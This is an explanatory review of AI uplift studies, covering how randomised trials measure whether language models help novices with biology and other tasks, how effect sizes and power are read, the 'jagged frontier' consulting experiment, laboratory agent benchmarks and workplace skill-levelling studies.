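# Uplift studies: whether foundation models help novices with technical and biological tasks

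## What an uplift study is and how its results are expressed

An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with access to an AI model to what similar people achieve without it. The uplift is the improvement the model causes. Researchers have run these experiments with office workers, programmers, lawyers and students, and have also tested people with little or no scientific training on biology tasks. Governments and AI companies are particularly interested in the biology experiments because the skills that let a beginner do legitimate laboratory work could also be used to cause harm.

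The models in these studies are foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on very broad data and people use for many purposes. Most of the studies concern language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they can answer questions, write code and hold long conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

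An uplift study tests what a person can do with a model that the same person could not do with a search engine. The comparison matters because people can already search for textbooks, journals, instructional videos and discussion forums. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, define uplift this way in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. They count as uplift only what a model adds to public tools such as internet search and the open literature. Under this definition, a model that repeats what an encyclopaedia already explains well gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

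The term "uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for such experiments, collects several conflicting ones. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies, calls the term a misnomer because it presumes a gain, and some trials have found that AI access did not improve performance.

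Researchers who study work and researchers who study misuse both came to use randomised trials. Those who study work wanted to know whether AI makes people more productive, and they borrowed the method from medicine and the social sciences; an experiment with management consultants is a well-known early case. Misuse researchers relied at first on test questions and on red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous output. Neither method has a comparison group, so neither can measure how much the model adds, and misuse researchers turned to trials as well. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials and seven dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. An average result suits a manager, who cares about the average worker, but it can hide the rare person who gains a great deal, who may matter more to a security official.

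### Why a model's own test score does not settle the matter

Developers routinely test a model by itself on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are quick to rerun, and for some years their results were also reassuring, because a model that knew less than the experts could hardly replace one. The results no longer provide that reassurance. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay from METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

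A high score does not prove that a model can help a beginner succeed at a task, though. Even if the model can answer an expert's question, the beginner must know what to ask, describe the problem correctly, notice when an answer is wrong, and then act on it. Getting the best available help out of a model is usually called elicitation, and people differ widely in how well they do it. METR points out that a trial measures the model's ability and the user's ability to exploit it together.

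Novices using a language model can score higher or lower than the model does alone, so their result can't be worked out from the model's score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the same questions to novices with language models and to the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, the standalone models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best standalone model 0.211.

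Benchmarks also don't measure how well people do without the model. If a model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and a patient person with a search engine does the same, the model provides no uplift in accuracy on that test, though it may save time.

### How a trial works

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants at random to work with or without the model. This matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who do not. They may be keener, younger or better with computers, and any of these differences could explain a better result. Random assignment balances the groups on average in every respect, including those that nobody thought to measure. Small groups can still differ by chance, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers with fewer than 500 participants to sort them by expertise and AI experience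 first, then randomise within each category.

The people without the model usually form an internet-only group. They may search the web, read papers and watch videos, but they may not use language models. This rule has become harder to follow because search engines now place AI summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues told their control participants to use a search tab without such summaries. Anthropic has described its comparison condition as "2023 level online resources". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, quotes this phrase and warns that parts of today's internet already look quite different. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues drew a comparison with drug trials, where a patient in the control group probably cannot get the drug. A participant in an AI trial, however, can open a chatbot at home. If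 many do so, the groups become more alike and the trial understates the uplift.

The comparison group also determines what an uplift study measures. A comparison with an internet-only group measures what language models have added since they appeared. A company about to release a new model may want to know only what that model adds to the ones anyone can already download, which an internet-only comparison can't measure.

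Some designs have more than two groups. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model on the first day and revise it with the model on the second. Another group only wrote a plan, without the model, and a third had the model from the start. This let them estimate separately how much the model helps with creating a plan and with improving one. The second estimate is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may come from the extra day of work.

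Before a trial begins, careful researchers pre-register it by depositing a dated public record of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to the main reporting guideline for medical trials, treats registration before anyone joins a group as minimum good practice. The record names a primary outcome, the one result on which the trial will be judged. Suppose a model makes no difference and a researcher checks 20 separate measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one of them will appear to show an effect. A researcher who has named the primary outcome in advance cannot present that measure as the main result unnoticed.

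Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. Participants in an uplift study cannot be blinded, because they know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may change how hard they try. Graders can be blinded, as in a laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, where participants handed in samples under code names and two couriers mixed both groups' samples before assessment (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Written work is harder to disguise. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the assisted novices wrote answers about 38 words longer than the others did, with more step-by-step lists, so an attentive grader might well have guessed who had used a model.

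Some participants drop out, so researchers must decide whom to count. An "intention-to-treat" analysis counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they turned up or used the model. A "per-protocol" analysis counts only those who took part fully. The per-protocol analysis is more likely to mislead, even though it sounds more sensible. If people who get poor advice from a model get discouraged and leave, those who remain in the assisted group are the ones it suited, and the groups are no longer comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore makes intention-to-treat the main analysis.

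The choice of which participants to count can change how a result is interpreted. In the Active Site trial, 153 people entered and 128 took part fully. For one task, growing cells, the P value was 0.059 among all 153 and 0.025 among the 128. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference, and researchers customarily call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05. The result for this task was therefore significant only among the 128. The result for all 153 is a more trustworthy estimate of what access to the model causes, while the result for the 128 hints at what access might do for people who persist.

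### Novices and the four levels of task

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of harmful organisms. Researchers in the field worry that models could help novices do dangerous biology, which has so far required training that few people have. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a model can supply the missing expertise, the number of people able to attempt harm grows. Trained specialists have less to gain in relative terms because they start from a higher level. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a well-equipped group receives it, a possibility that a trial on novices does not test.

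Studies define novices differently. Hong and colleagues admitted people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory methods, and half of their participants came from biological fields of study. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in the subject but no completed degree. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' descriptions of their own backgrounds. None of these samples contains the people security services worry about, so researchers have to hope that pay and bonuses will make participants about as persistent as someone determined to do harm.

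The task in an uplift study matters at least as much as who the participants are. The tasks fall into four levels, ranging from desk work to laboratory work.

- **Answering questions.** Participants choose or write answers to set problems, and an answer key decides the score. These studies are comparatively easy to run with many questions, and they measure access to knowledge and some reasoning.
- **Writing a plan.** Participants describe on paper how they would carry out a project. No key exists, so experts grade the plan for accuracy and completeness, or estimate its chance of success. The score is an opinion, and a good study reports how far the graders agreed.
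- **Computational work.** Participants write code or analyse biological data. They have to produce something that works, and a program can often check whether it does.
- **Work by hand.** Participants handle cells, liquids and equipment in a wet lab, and instruments measure what they made. Here tacit knowledge enters, the know-how that people acquire by practice or by watching and find hard to put into words.

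Biologists call a task *in silico* if a person does it entirely on a computer or in writing, which covers everything on the list except work by hand. The distinction between in silico tasks and laboratory work is the important one for biosecurity. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of skill stops untrained people in biology more often than a lack of knowledge does, and they use "real uplift" only for gains in practical ability. Several of the specialists consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered written plans a highly dubious proxy for a real threat.

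Written and computational studies, however, are cheaper, can involve more people, and let participants choose among several approaches, whereas a laboratory may be able to equip only one. A laboratory trial must also use a harmless proxy task that calls for skills a harmful one would need, and no one can say exactly how good the proxy is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* rightly advises against comparing uplift figures from different levels directly. A doubling of correct answers in a quiz is not equivalent to a doubling of completed laboratory procedures.

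### Differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

Researchers can express one result in several ways, even on a single task. In an invented trial with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed in the internet-only group and 25 in the assisted group.

The simplest measure is the difference in success rates, which here is 25% minus 10%, or 15 percentage points. Giving the model to 100 people therefore produces 15 additional successes, or about one for every seven people.

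The risk ratio is the success rate of assisted people divided by that of unassisted people. Here 25% divided by 10% is 2.5, so assisted people are two and a half times as likely to succeed. In an uplift study, "risk" means the chance of success; the word comes from medicine, where the outcome is often death or illness.

The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds, meaning successes per failure. In the internet-only group 10 people succeed and 90 fail, so the odds are 10/90, or about 0.11. In the assisted group the odds are 25/75, or about 0.33, which makes the odds ratio 3.0. Statisticians like odds ratios because a common method, logistic regression, produces them directly and can adjust for differences between people and tasks. But readers tend to take "an odds ratio of 3" to mean "three times as likely". *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a review of published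 trials, notes that odds ratios tend to be higher than risk ratios, sometimes substantially. The two are nearly equal when success is rare, but the gap widens as success becomes more common, as these invented cases show.

| Internet-only group | Assisted group | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 3.0 |
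| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4.0 | 16.0 |

A newspaper could report either of the last two rows as AI making people "four times as likely to succeed". Yet in one row 96 people in 100 still fail with the model, while in the other most people fail without it and most succeed with it. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* warns that ratios can exaggerate how large an effect appears when the outcome is rare, and that very few medical trials report an absolute measure alongside the relative one, although the guidelines recommend it.

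A ratio can also make a difference look too small. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* gives the example of a hospital trial in which 18.3% of patients on one drug died and 17.5% of those on another. The risk ratio of 1.05 looks negligible, but the estimated difference of 0.93 percentage points would mean nearly one extra death for every hundred patients, although the data were just compatible with no difference.

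Ratios usually vary less between populations than differences do, so a researcher applying a finding to people with a lower starting rate may do better with the ratio. Reporting the success rate in each group serves readers best, since they can calculate the other measures from those rates.

Zhang and colleagues state that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but they label the accompanying interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as one for an odds ratio. They report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which implies a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. The 4.16 figure is therefore best read as a ratio of odds. The effect is large by any measure, although assisted novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

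These measures also don't show how much a gain matters. Three extra successes in a hundred attempts could be trivial or intolerable, depending on how many people will try and what happens when one succeeds.

### Uncertainty, power and tasks of the wrong difficulty

A trial includes only a small sample of people, and a different sample would give a different result, so researchers report a range. In the invented trial, with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points for the difference and from 1.3 to 4.9 for the risk ratio. Strictly, "95%" means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

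Most people want to say that the true value probably lies in a particular range, and a credible interval lets them say so. It comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a range of plausible values and their probabilities, called a prior, and updates it using the data. Given the prior and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in a 95% credible interval. But an analyst with a different prior may get a different interval, especially when there is little data.

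If the invented trial had only 20 people per group and the same success rates, 2 people would succeed without the model and 5 with it. The difference would still be 15 points, but the interval would widen to about −8 to 38. The data would be consistent with a model that lowers the success rate somewhat or one that raises it by about 33 points, so it would be wrong to report the result as "no uplift".

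A study's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. By a standard calculation, a trial with 100 people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 25% at the usual 0.05 threshold. The median study discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants in total. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would detect the same rise little more than half the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 before anyone announces a new effect of AI, on the grounds that false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. The stricter rule is defensible, but even the trial with 100 people per group would then miss the effect about half the time, which matters when the worry is overlooking a danger.

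Power depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the number of people. If the risk ratio stays at 2.5 but the success rates fall to 1% and 2.5%, a trial with 100 people per group would produce, on average, one success in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers would need about 1,200 people per group to regain 80% power. This problem is called a floor effect. When nearly everyone fails, a model may help people a good deal without changing the final number of successes.

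A task can also be too easy to show much uplift, which is called a ceiling effect. If 95% of the internet-only group succeed, the assisted group can gain at most 5 points, and the risk ratio cannot exceed about 1.05, even if everyone in the assisted group succeeds. Based on the Los Alamos laboratory pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended tasks that very few people can complete without AI. Such tasks avoid the ceiling effect but risk a floor effect in a small trial.

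Choosing the right difficulty requires a reasonable estimate of how novices will do on their own, and even experts estimate this badly. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the assisted group would complete the main sequence of tasks. Far fewer participants completed it, and the researchers later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.0 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3.0.

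Researchers can guard against this by running larger pilots, or by recording how far each person gets through a task as well as whether they finish. Partial progress can show help that a count of finishers misses, though it is a weaker guide to whether anyone could complete the work. A trial that turns out too hard is still useful for planning later ones. METR notes that before the Active Site trial, specialists disagreed widely about what novices can do in a laboratory without AI. The next team to plan such a study can start from a measured rate of novice success.

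## Tasks on which AI help raises performance and tasks on which it lowers it

A trial can mislead even when its task is of the right difficulty, because a model that helps people with one task may harm their work on another that looks no harder. Researchers call the uneven boundary between such tasks the jagged frontier. People do better with AI than without it on tasks inside the frontier, and worse on tasks outside it. The boundary surprises people because they tend to judge a model as they would a colleague, and a colleague who writes an excellent market analysis can presumably also make sense of interview notes.

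Strictly, the frontier describes how people perform when working with a model. If a model fails at a task but its users notice and do the work themselves, they lose only a little time. Many writers now use "jagged" more loosely, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, for models whose own abilities vary sharply from task to task. The frontier can't exist without this variation, but the variation does not prove that anyone's work gets worse.

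### The consulting experiment

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 758 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy that accepts about 1% of its applicants. The researchers gave some of the consultants GPT-4, the most capable model available in mid-2023. They released a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026.

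The researchers randomly divided the consultants between two sets of tasks. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering (videos and documents on how to word requests). Participants had good reason to try because the firm gave those who made an honest effort recognition that counts towards annual bonuses, withheld it from the bottom 5%, and praised the top 20% to their supervisors.

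For the tasks inside the frontier, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for an underserved market. They worked through up to 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market, drafting a press release and writing a memo to employees. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple requests of this kind. Three business students, who did not know which consultants had used AI, graded each answer from 1 to 10.

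The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers had adapted this case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would reach the wrong conclusion.

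| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks (inside the frontier)** | | | |
| Quality, 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case (outside the frontier)** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence, 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

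Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more shoe tasks than those without it, or nearly two extra tasks each. They took 25.1% less time, or about 21 minutes less, to reach the last task. The quality of their answers was about 32% higher.

The measured gain in quality depended on who graded the answers and what they looked for. It rose to between 36% and 39% when design students with experience in footwear regraded all 18 tasks, and fell to between 12% and 14% when such students rated individual shoe ideas for creativity alone. The gain appeared in every regrading, so it was not peculiar to the original graders. But all the graders assessed the same consultants' answers, which is a weaker check than repeating the experiment with other people.

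On the brand case, correct answers fell by 19 percentage points across the two GPT-4 groups combined, or about one extra wrong recommendation for every five people given the model. The paper's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 3.5 to 24 points with GPT-4 alone and from 14 to 35 points with GPT-4 and the overview. Access to GPT-4 clearly lowered performance on this case, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

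The consultants who had received prompting advice did worst. The advice may have made them trust the model more, but the gap between the two GPT-4 groups has a P value of 0.08, so it could also be due to chance. On the shoe tasks, consultants who received the same advice did slightly better work.

Consultants who used GPT-4 also wrote more convincing answers, whether or not the answers were right. Graders who did not know the correct recommendation scored each answer for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Without AI, wrong answers averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. The researchers estimated that wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7. A manager who judged answers by the quality of their arguments would therefore often have preferred a wrong answer written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

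### Gains for weaker and stronger consultants

On the shoe tasks, weaker consultants appeared to gain more than stronger ones. The journal version shows this in a chart that splits the consultants who had GPT-4 into halves by baseline score. Harvard Business School's summary of that version, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), reports an improvement of 31% for the lower half and 11% for the upper half. Press accounts based on the 2023 working paper may give other percentages.

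Neither percentage isolates the effect of AI, because the chart compares each half's baseline scores with its scores on the shoe tasks and leaves out the group without AI. Some people score in the lower half at baseline because they had a bad day, and they will tend to do better next time whatever tools they have. Others reach the upper half through luck and will tend to do worse. This regression to the mean can make weaker performers seem to gain more even when AI helps everyone equally.

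The effect could be considerable here, because baseline scores predicted later scores poorly. Across all 385 consultants, each extra point on the baseline task was associated with only about 0.17 of a point more on the shoe tasks. GPT-4 probably did narrow the gap, since it could supply competent prose and ideas to people who struggled to produce them, but it is unclear by how much. Even the "weaker" half would look highly skilled almost anywhere else, and findings from other occupations are mixed on who gains most.

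### From an uneven model to over-reliance

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that the losses on the brand case occurred because users cannot tell which side of the frontier a task falls on, since how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for a model. They add that users trust the model where they should not because it does so well on neighbouring tasks. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when one's own judgement would have served better.

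The experiment gives little support for the claim about difficulty. The researchers designed the two sets of tasks to be comparably complex, but they graded one for quality and marked the other right or wrong, so the scores can't show whether people found them equally hard. Later tests of models working alone are more persuasive. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%.

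The "jagged" frontier may still follow a pattern. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who found that AI tends to help more with creating content than with making decisions. The consulting results fit this pattern. People with GPT-4 wrote better on both sets of tasks, including the brand case, and did worse only at choosing the brand. If the pattern holds widely, users can partly protect themselves by checking a model's decisions more carefully than its drafts.

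The consultants gave the wrong answer more often when they had GPT-4, which is indirect evidence that they could not tell where the frontier lay. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why it matters whether users can tell where a model fails. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 tasks right. If the ten failures share an obvious feature, the user can do those ten by hand and leave the rest to the model. Otherwise, the user must either check all 100 or accept ten errors. Two models with the same average score can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

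Learning one model's weak spots may not help much with another. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on about 100 engineering tasks. Scores for the two leading agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

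There is better evidence for over-reliance, although it too is circumstantial. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and the group without it was right 84% of the time, so most of those who had it could presumably have solved the case alone. Those with GPT-4 also finished sooner, even though the firm did not reward speed. They seem to have received a plausible answer and stopped searching. But the researchers randomised access to the model, not trust in it, so other explanations are possible. For example, reading and editing GPT-4's output may have drawn attention away from the interview notes. Over-reliance was also far from universal, since about 65% of the people with GPT-4 recommended the right brand even though the model tended towards the wrong one.

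The experiment shows that access to AI can make capable people worse at their own kind of work. It cannot show how often this happens in ordinary consulting, because it included only one task outside the frontier, and that task was designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The researchers registered their design and outcomes in advance, but the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

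The results also don't apply directly to novices. Bad advice can greatly lower the success rate of consultants who would be right 84% of the time without AI. It can lower the rate of novices who would succeed 5% of the time by at most five percentage points, and even an unreliable model may raise it. Novices may act on errors that a specialist would catch, but this over-reliance is therefore more likely to reduce their gain than to cause a loss. They can also fail to make good use of a good model, which may be one reason why assisted novices sometimes score below the model alone.

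### Whether better models have smoothed the frontier

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model may well solve the brand case without help. Some gaps that looked lasting have closed quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, listed unfamiliar reasoning puzzles among people's more durable advantages over AI. People succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts at one set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, while leading models scored under 5% when the set came out in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Users who learned from the earlier puzzles to distrust models on unfamiliar reasoning would now be following an outdated rule.

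*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a finding that robots complete only 12% of real household tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's general index of capabilities. These results show that the models' own abilities are still uneven, but not whether current models still lower their users' performance on some tasks.

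### Reading laboratory evidence and choosing experiments

Two tests from autumn 2026 show this unevenness in biology. Both scored agents working alone, so neither measures uplift.

In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it from real experiments with Ligo, which designs enzymes. The agents interpret images and instrument readings, look for errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, according to DeepTech深科技's Chinese news report *AI科学家的最后一关* (roughly "The AI scientist's last hurdle", 2026). OpenAI warns that a higher score does not make a model's laboratory judgements reliable.

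Two of Astra's errors show why a user's knowledge matters. In a counting task, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. A careful beginner with the same picture could catch that by recounting. In another task, it told two patterns in an image apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it selected the wrong colony. A person would have to understand the experiment to notice this error.

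Agents' scores can also fall sharply when the same type of work moves from a computer to real equipment. DeepTech深科技 describes a separate test, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 physical experiments. On tasks that required finding the best recipe for a mixture, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 in the laboratory. A simulation can leave out the measurement noise and equipment faults that affect every real experiment.

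Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for agents than reading results. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents 20 tasks from real records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records a laboratory had at a certain point and had to commit to a next step. The researchers, who work at the company Gamow Labs, marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the weakest agent met 18.4%.

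The agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The consulting experiment showed a similar division between drafting and deciding. The agents also tended to fail in the same places, unlike the two leading coding agents. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were met by none of the agents, so a user who asked a second model to check the first would often get no warning.

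The scores are low partly because Gamow Labs reworked any task that a model solved too easily, much as the consulting researchers looked for a case that GPT-4 would fail. The marking also treats the laboratory's decision as correct, although another choice may sometimes have been defensible. Gamow Labs sells tasks of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that agents still need them. The contrast between identifying and choosing is more informative than the overall scores, though the selection of tasks may have affected the contrast too.

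Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed to evidence the agent already had, without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra made all five decisions correctly, and its score on one task rose from 20% to 75%. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but needed someone to direct it to the right evidence. An experienced biologist might do this in ordinary conversation, but a novice would find it much harder. Because the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, the result shows how much the right hint can help, but not how often a user would think of it. They also ran each hinted task only once.

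## Whether the least skilled gain the most

Several well-known workplace studies found that weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Researchers call this skill levelling, and GPT-4 probably produced some of it among the consultants. Experts ought to gain the most, however, if an experienced biologist can direct a model better than a novice can.

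A weak worker can gain more than a strong one in percentage terms and still fall further behind. Suppose AI raises a weak worker's output from 10 units an hour to 15 and a strong worker's from 30 to 39. The weak worker has gained 50% and the strong one 30%, but the gap between them has grown from 20 units to 24. The gap narrows only if the weak worker gains more units than the strong one.

Studies also differ in whom they call inexperienced. People new to a job may be able and well prepared, and most improve within months anyway. People who are weak at a job may have done it for years, while those untrained in a field lack both its basic concepts and practice. Biosecurity researchers worry mainly about untrained people, but the best evidence that the least skilled gain the most comes from studies of people working in their own occupations.

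### The writing experiment

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, consultants, grant writers and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first without help. Before the second, the researchers introduced a random half to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and let them use it. Experienced professionals graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and better grades earned larger bonuses.

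On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and the group with it took 11 minutes less. The ChatGPT group's grades were also higher by 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

With ChatGPT, people who had scored badly on the first task gained one to two points on the second, while those who had scored well kept their high grades. Both groups saved about 10 minutes, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among those with it, for whom the first grade was a weak predictor of the second. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it would affect people with and without ChatGPT alike.

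The way people used ChatGPT suggests that weak and strong writers ended up with similar grades largely because they handed in similar text. A third of those offered it reported handing in its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited the text, but they worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output, and longer editing did not bring better grades.

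Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, because a short prompt could describe each one completely and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. The least skilled can catch up in this way only when the model can do nearly the whole job.

### The customer-support rollout

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 workers over many months. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered small-business owners' technical questions by chat for a large software company. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

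The company assigned the assistant at random only in a small pilot. It otherwise introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because the budget was limited and only two trainers ran the introductory sessions. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. In an average team, 5% of active workers had the assistant in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021. During the rollout, some workers therefore had the assistant while colleagues doing the same job did not yet have it.

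The researchers used these delays to make a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose a worker goes from 2.0 resolved chats an hour to 2.5 after getting the assistant, while colleagues who are still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The worker has improved by 0.5, but 0.2 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 0.3. The researchers made this comparison for all the workers at once with the equation

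y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β·AI(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the number of chats that worker *i* resolved per hour in month *t*. The term α is that worker's usual level, δ covers anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season, and X is time in the job. AI equals 1 once the worker has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the assistant's effect. The term ε is the variation these terms don't explain.

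Workers who later got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Without an adjustment for each worker's usual rate, the assistant seemed to add 0.47 chats an hour. Adjusting for that rate and for time in the job lowered the estimate to 0.30, a gain of 15%.

This reasoning assumes that workers who got the assistant would otherwise have followed the same trend as those without it. The assumption would fail if managers gave early access to people who were about to improve. To check, the researchers replaced each worker's starting date with the date the first person in the same team, office and company got access, which depends less on managers' views of individuals. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 chats an hour, so managers' choices probably did not create the effect. The pilot, in which the company randomly chose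 about half of some 50 workers, gave similar results. However, the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the chosen workers with all other workers without the assistant, which loses much of the benefit of randomising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers' skill by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction. With the assistant, the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more chats an hour, a 36% increase. The top fifth showed no significant change in chats resolved, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Similarly, workers with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more chats an hour, while those with more than a year showed no measurable gain. Each comparison controlled for the other factor, so the assistant evidently helped both new workers and less skilled ones.

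Regression to the mean is a greater worry here than in the writing experiment, because the researchers ranked workers by their results from shortly before they got the assistant. Output then rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas regression alone would have lowered it in the top third. But some regression could have occurred alongside a general rise, and it may have exaggerated the gap in gains. The result for new workers is more reliable, because how long someone has been in a job does not depend on a recent run of good or bad luck.

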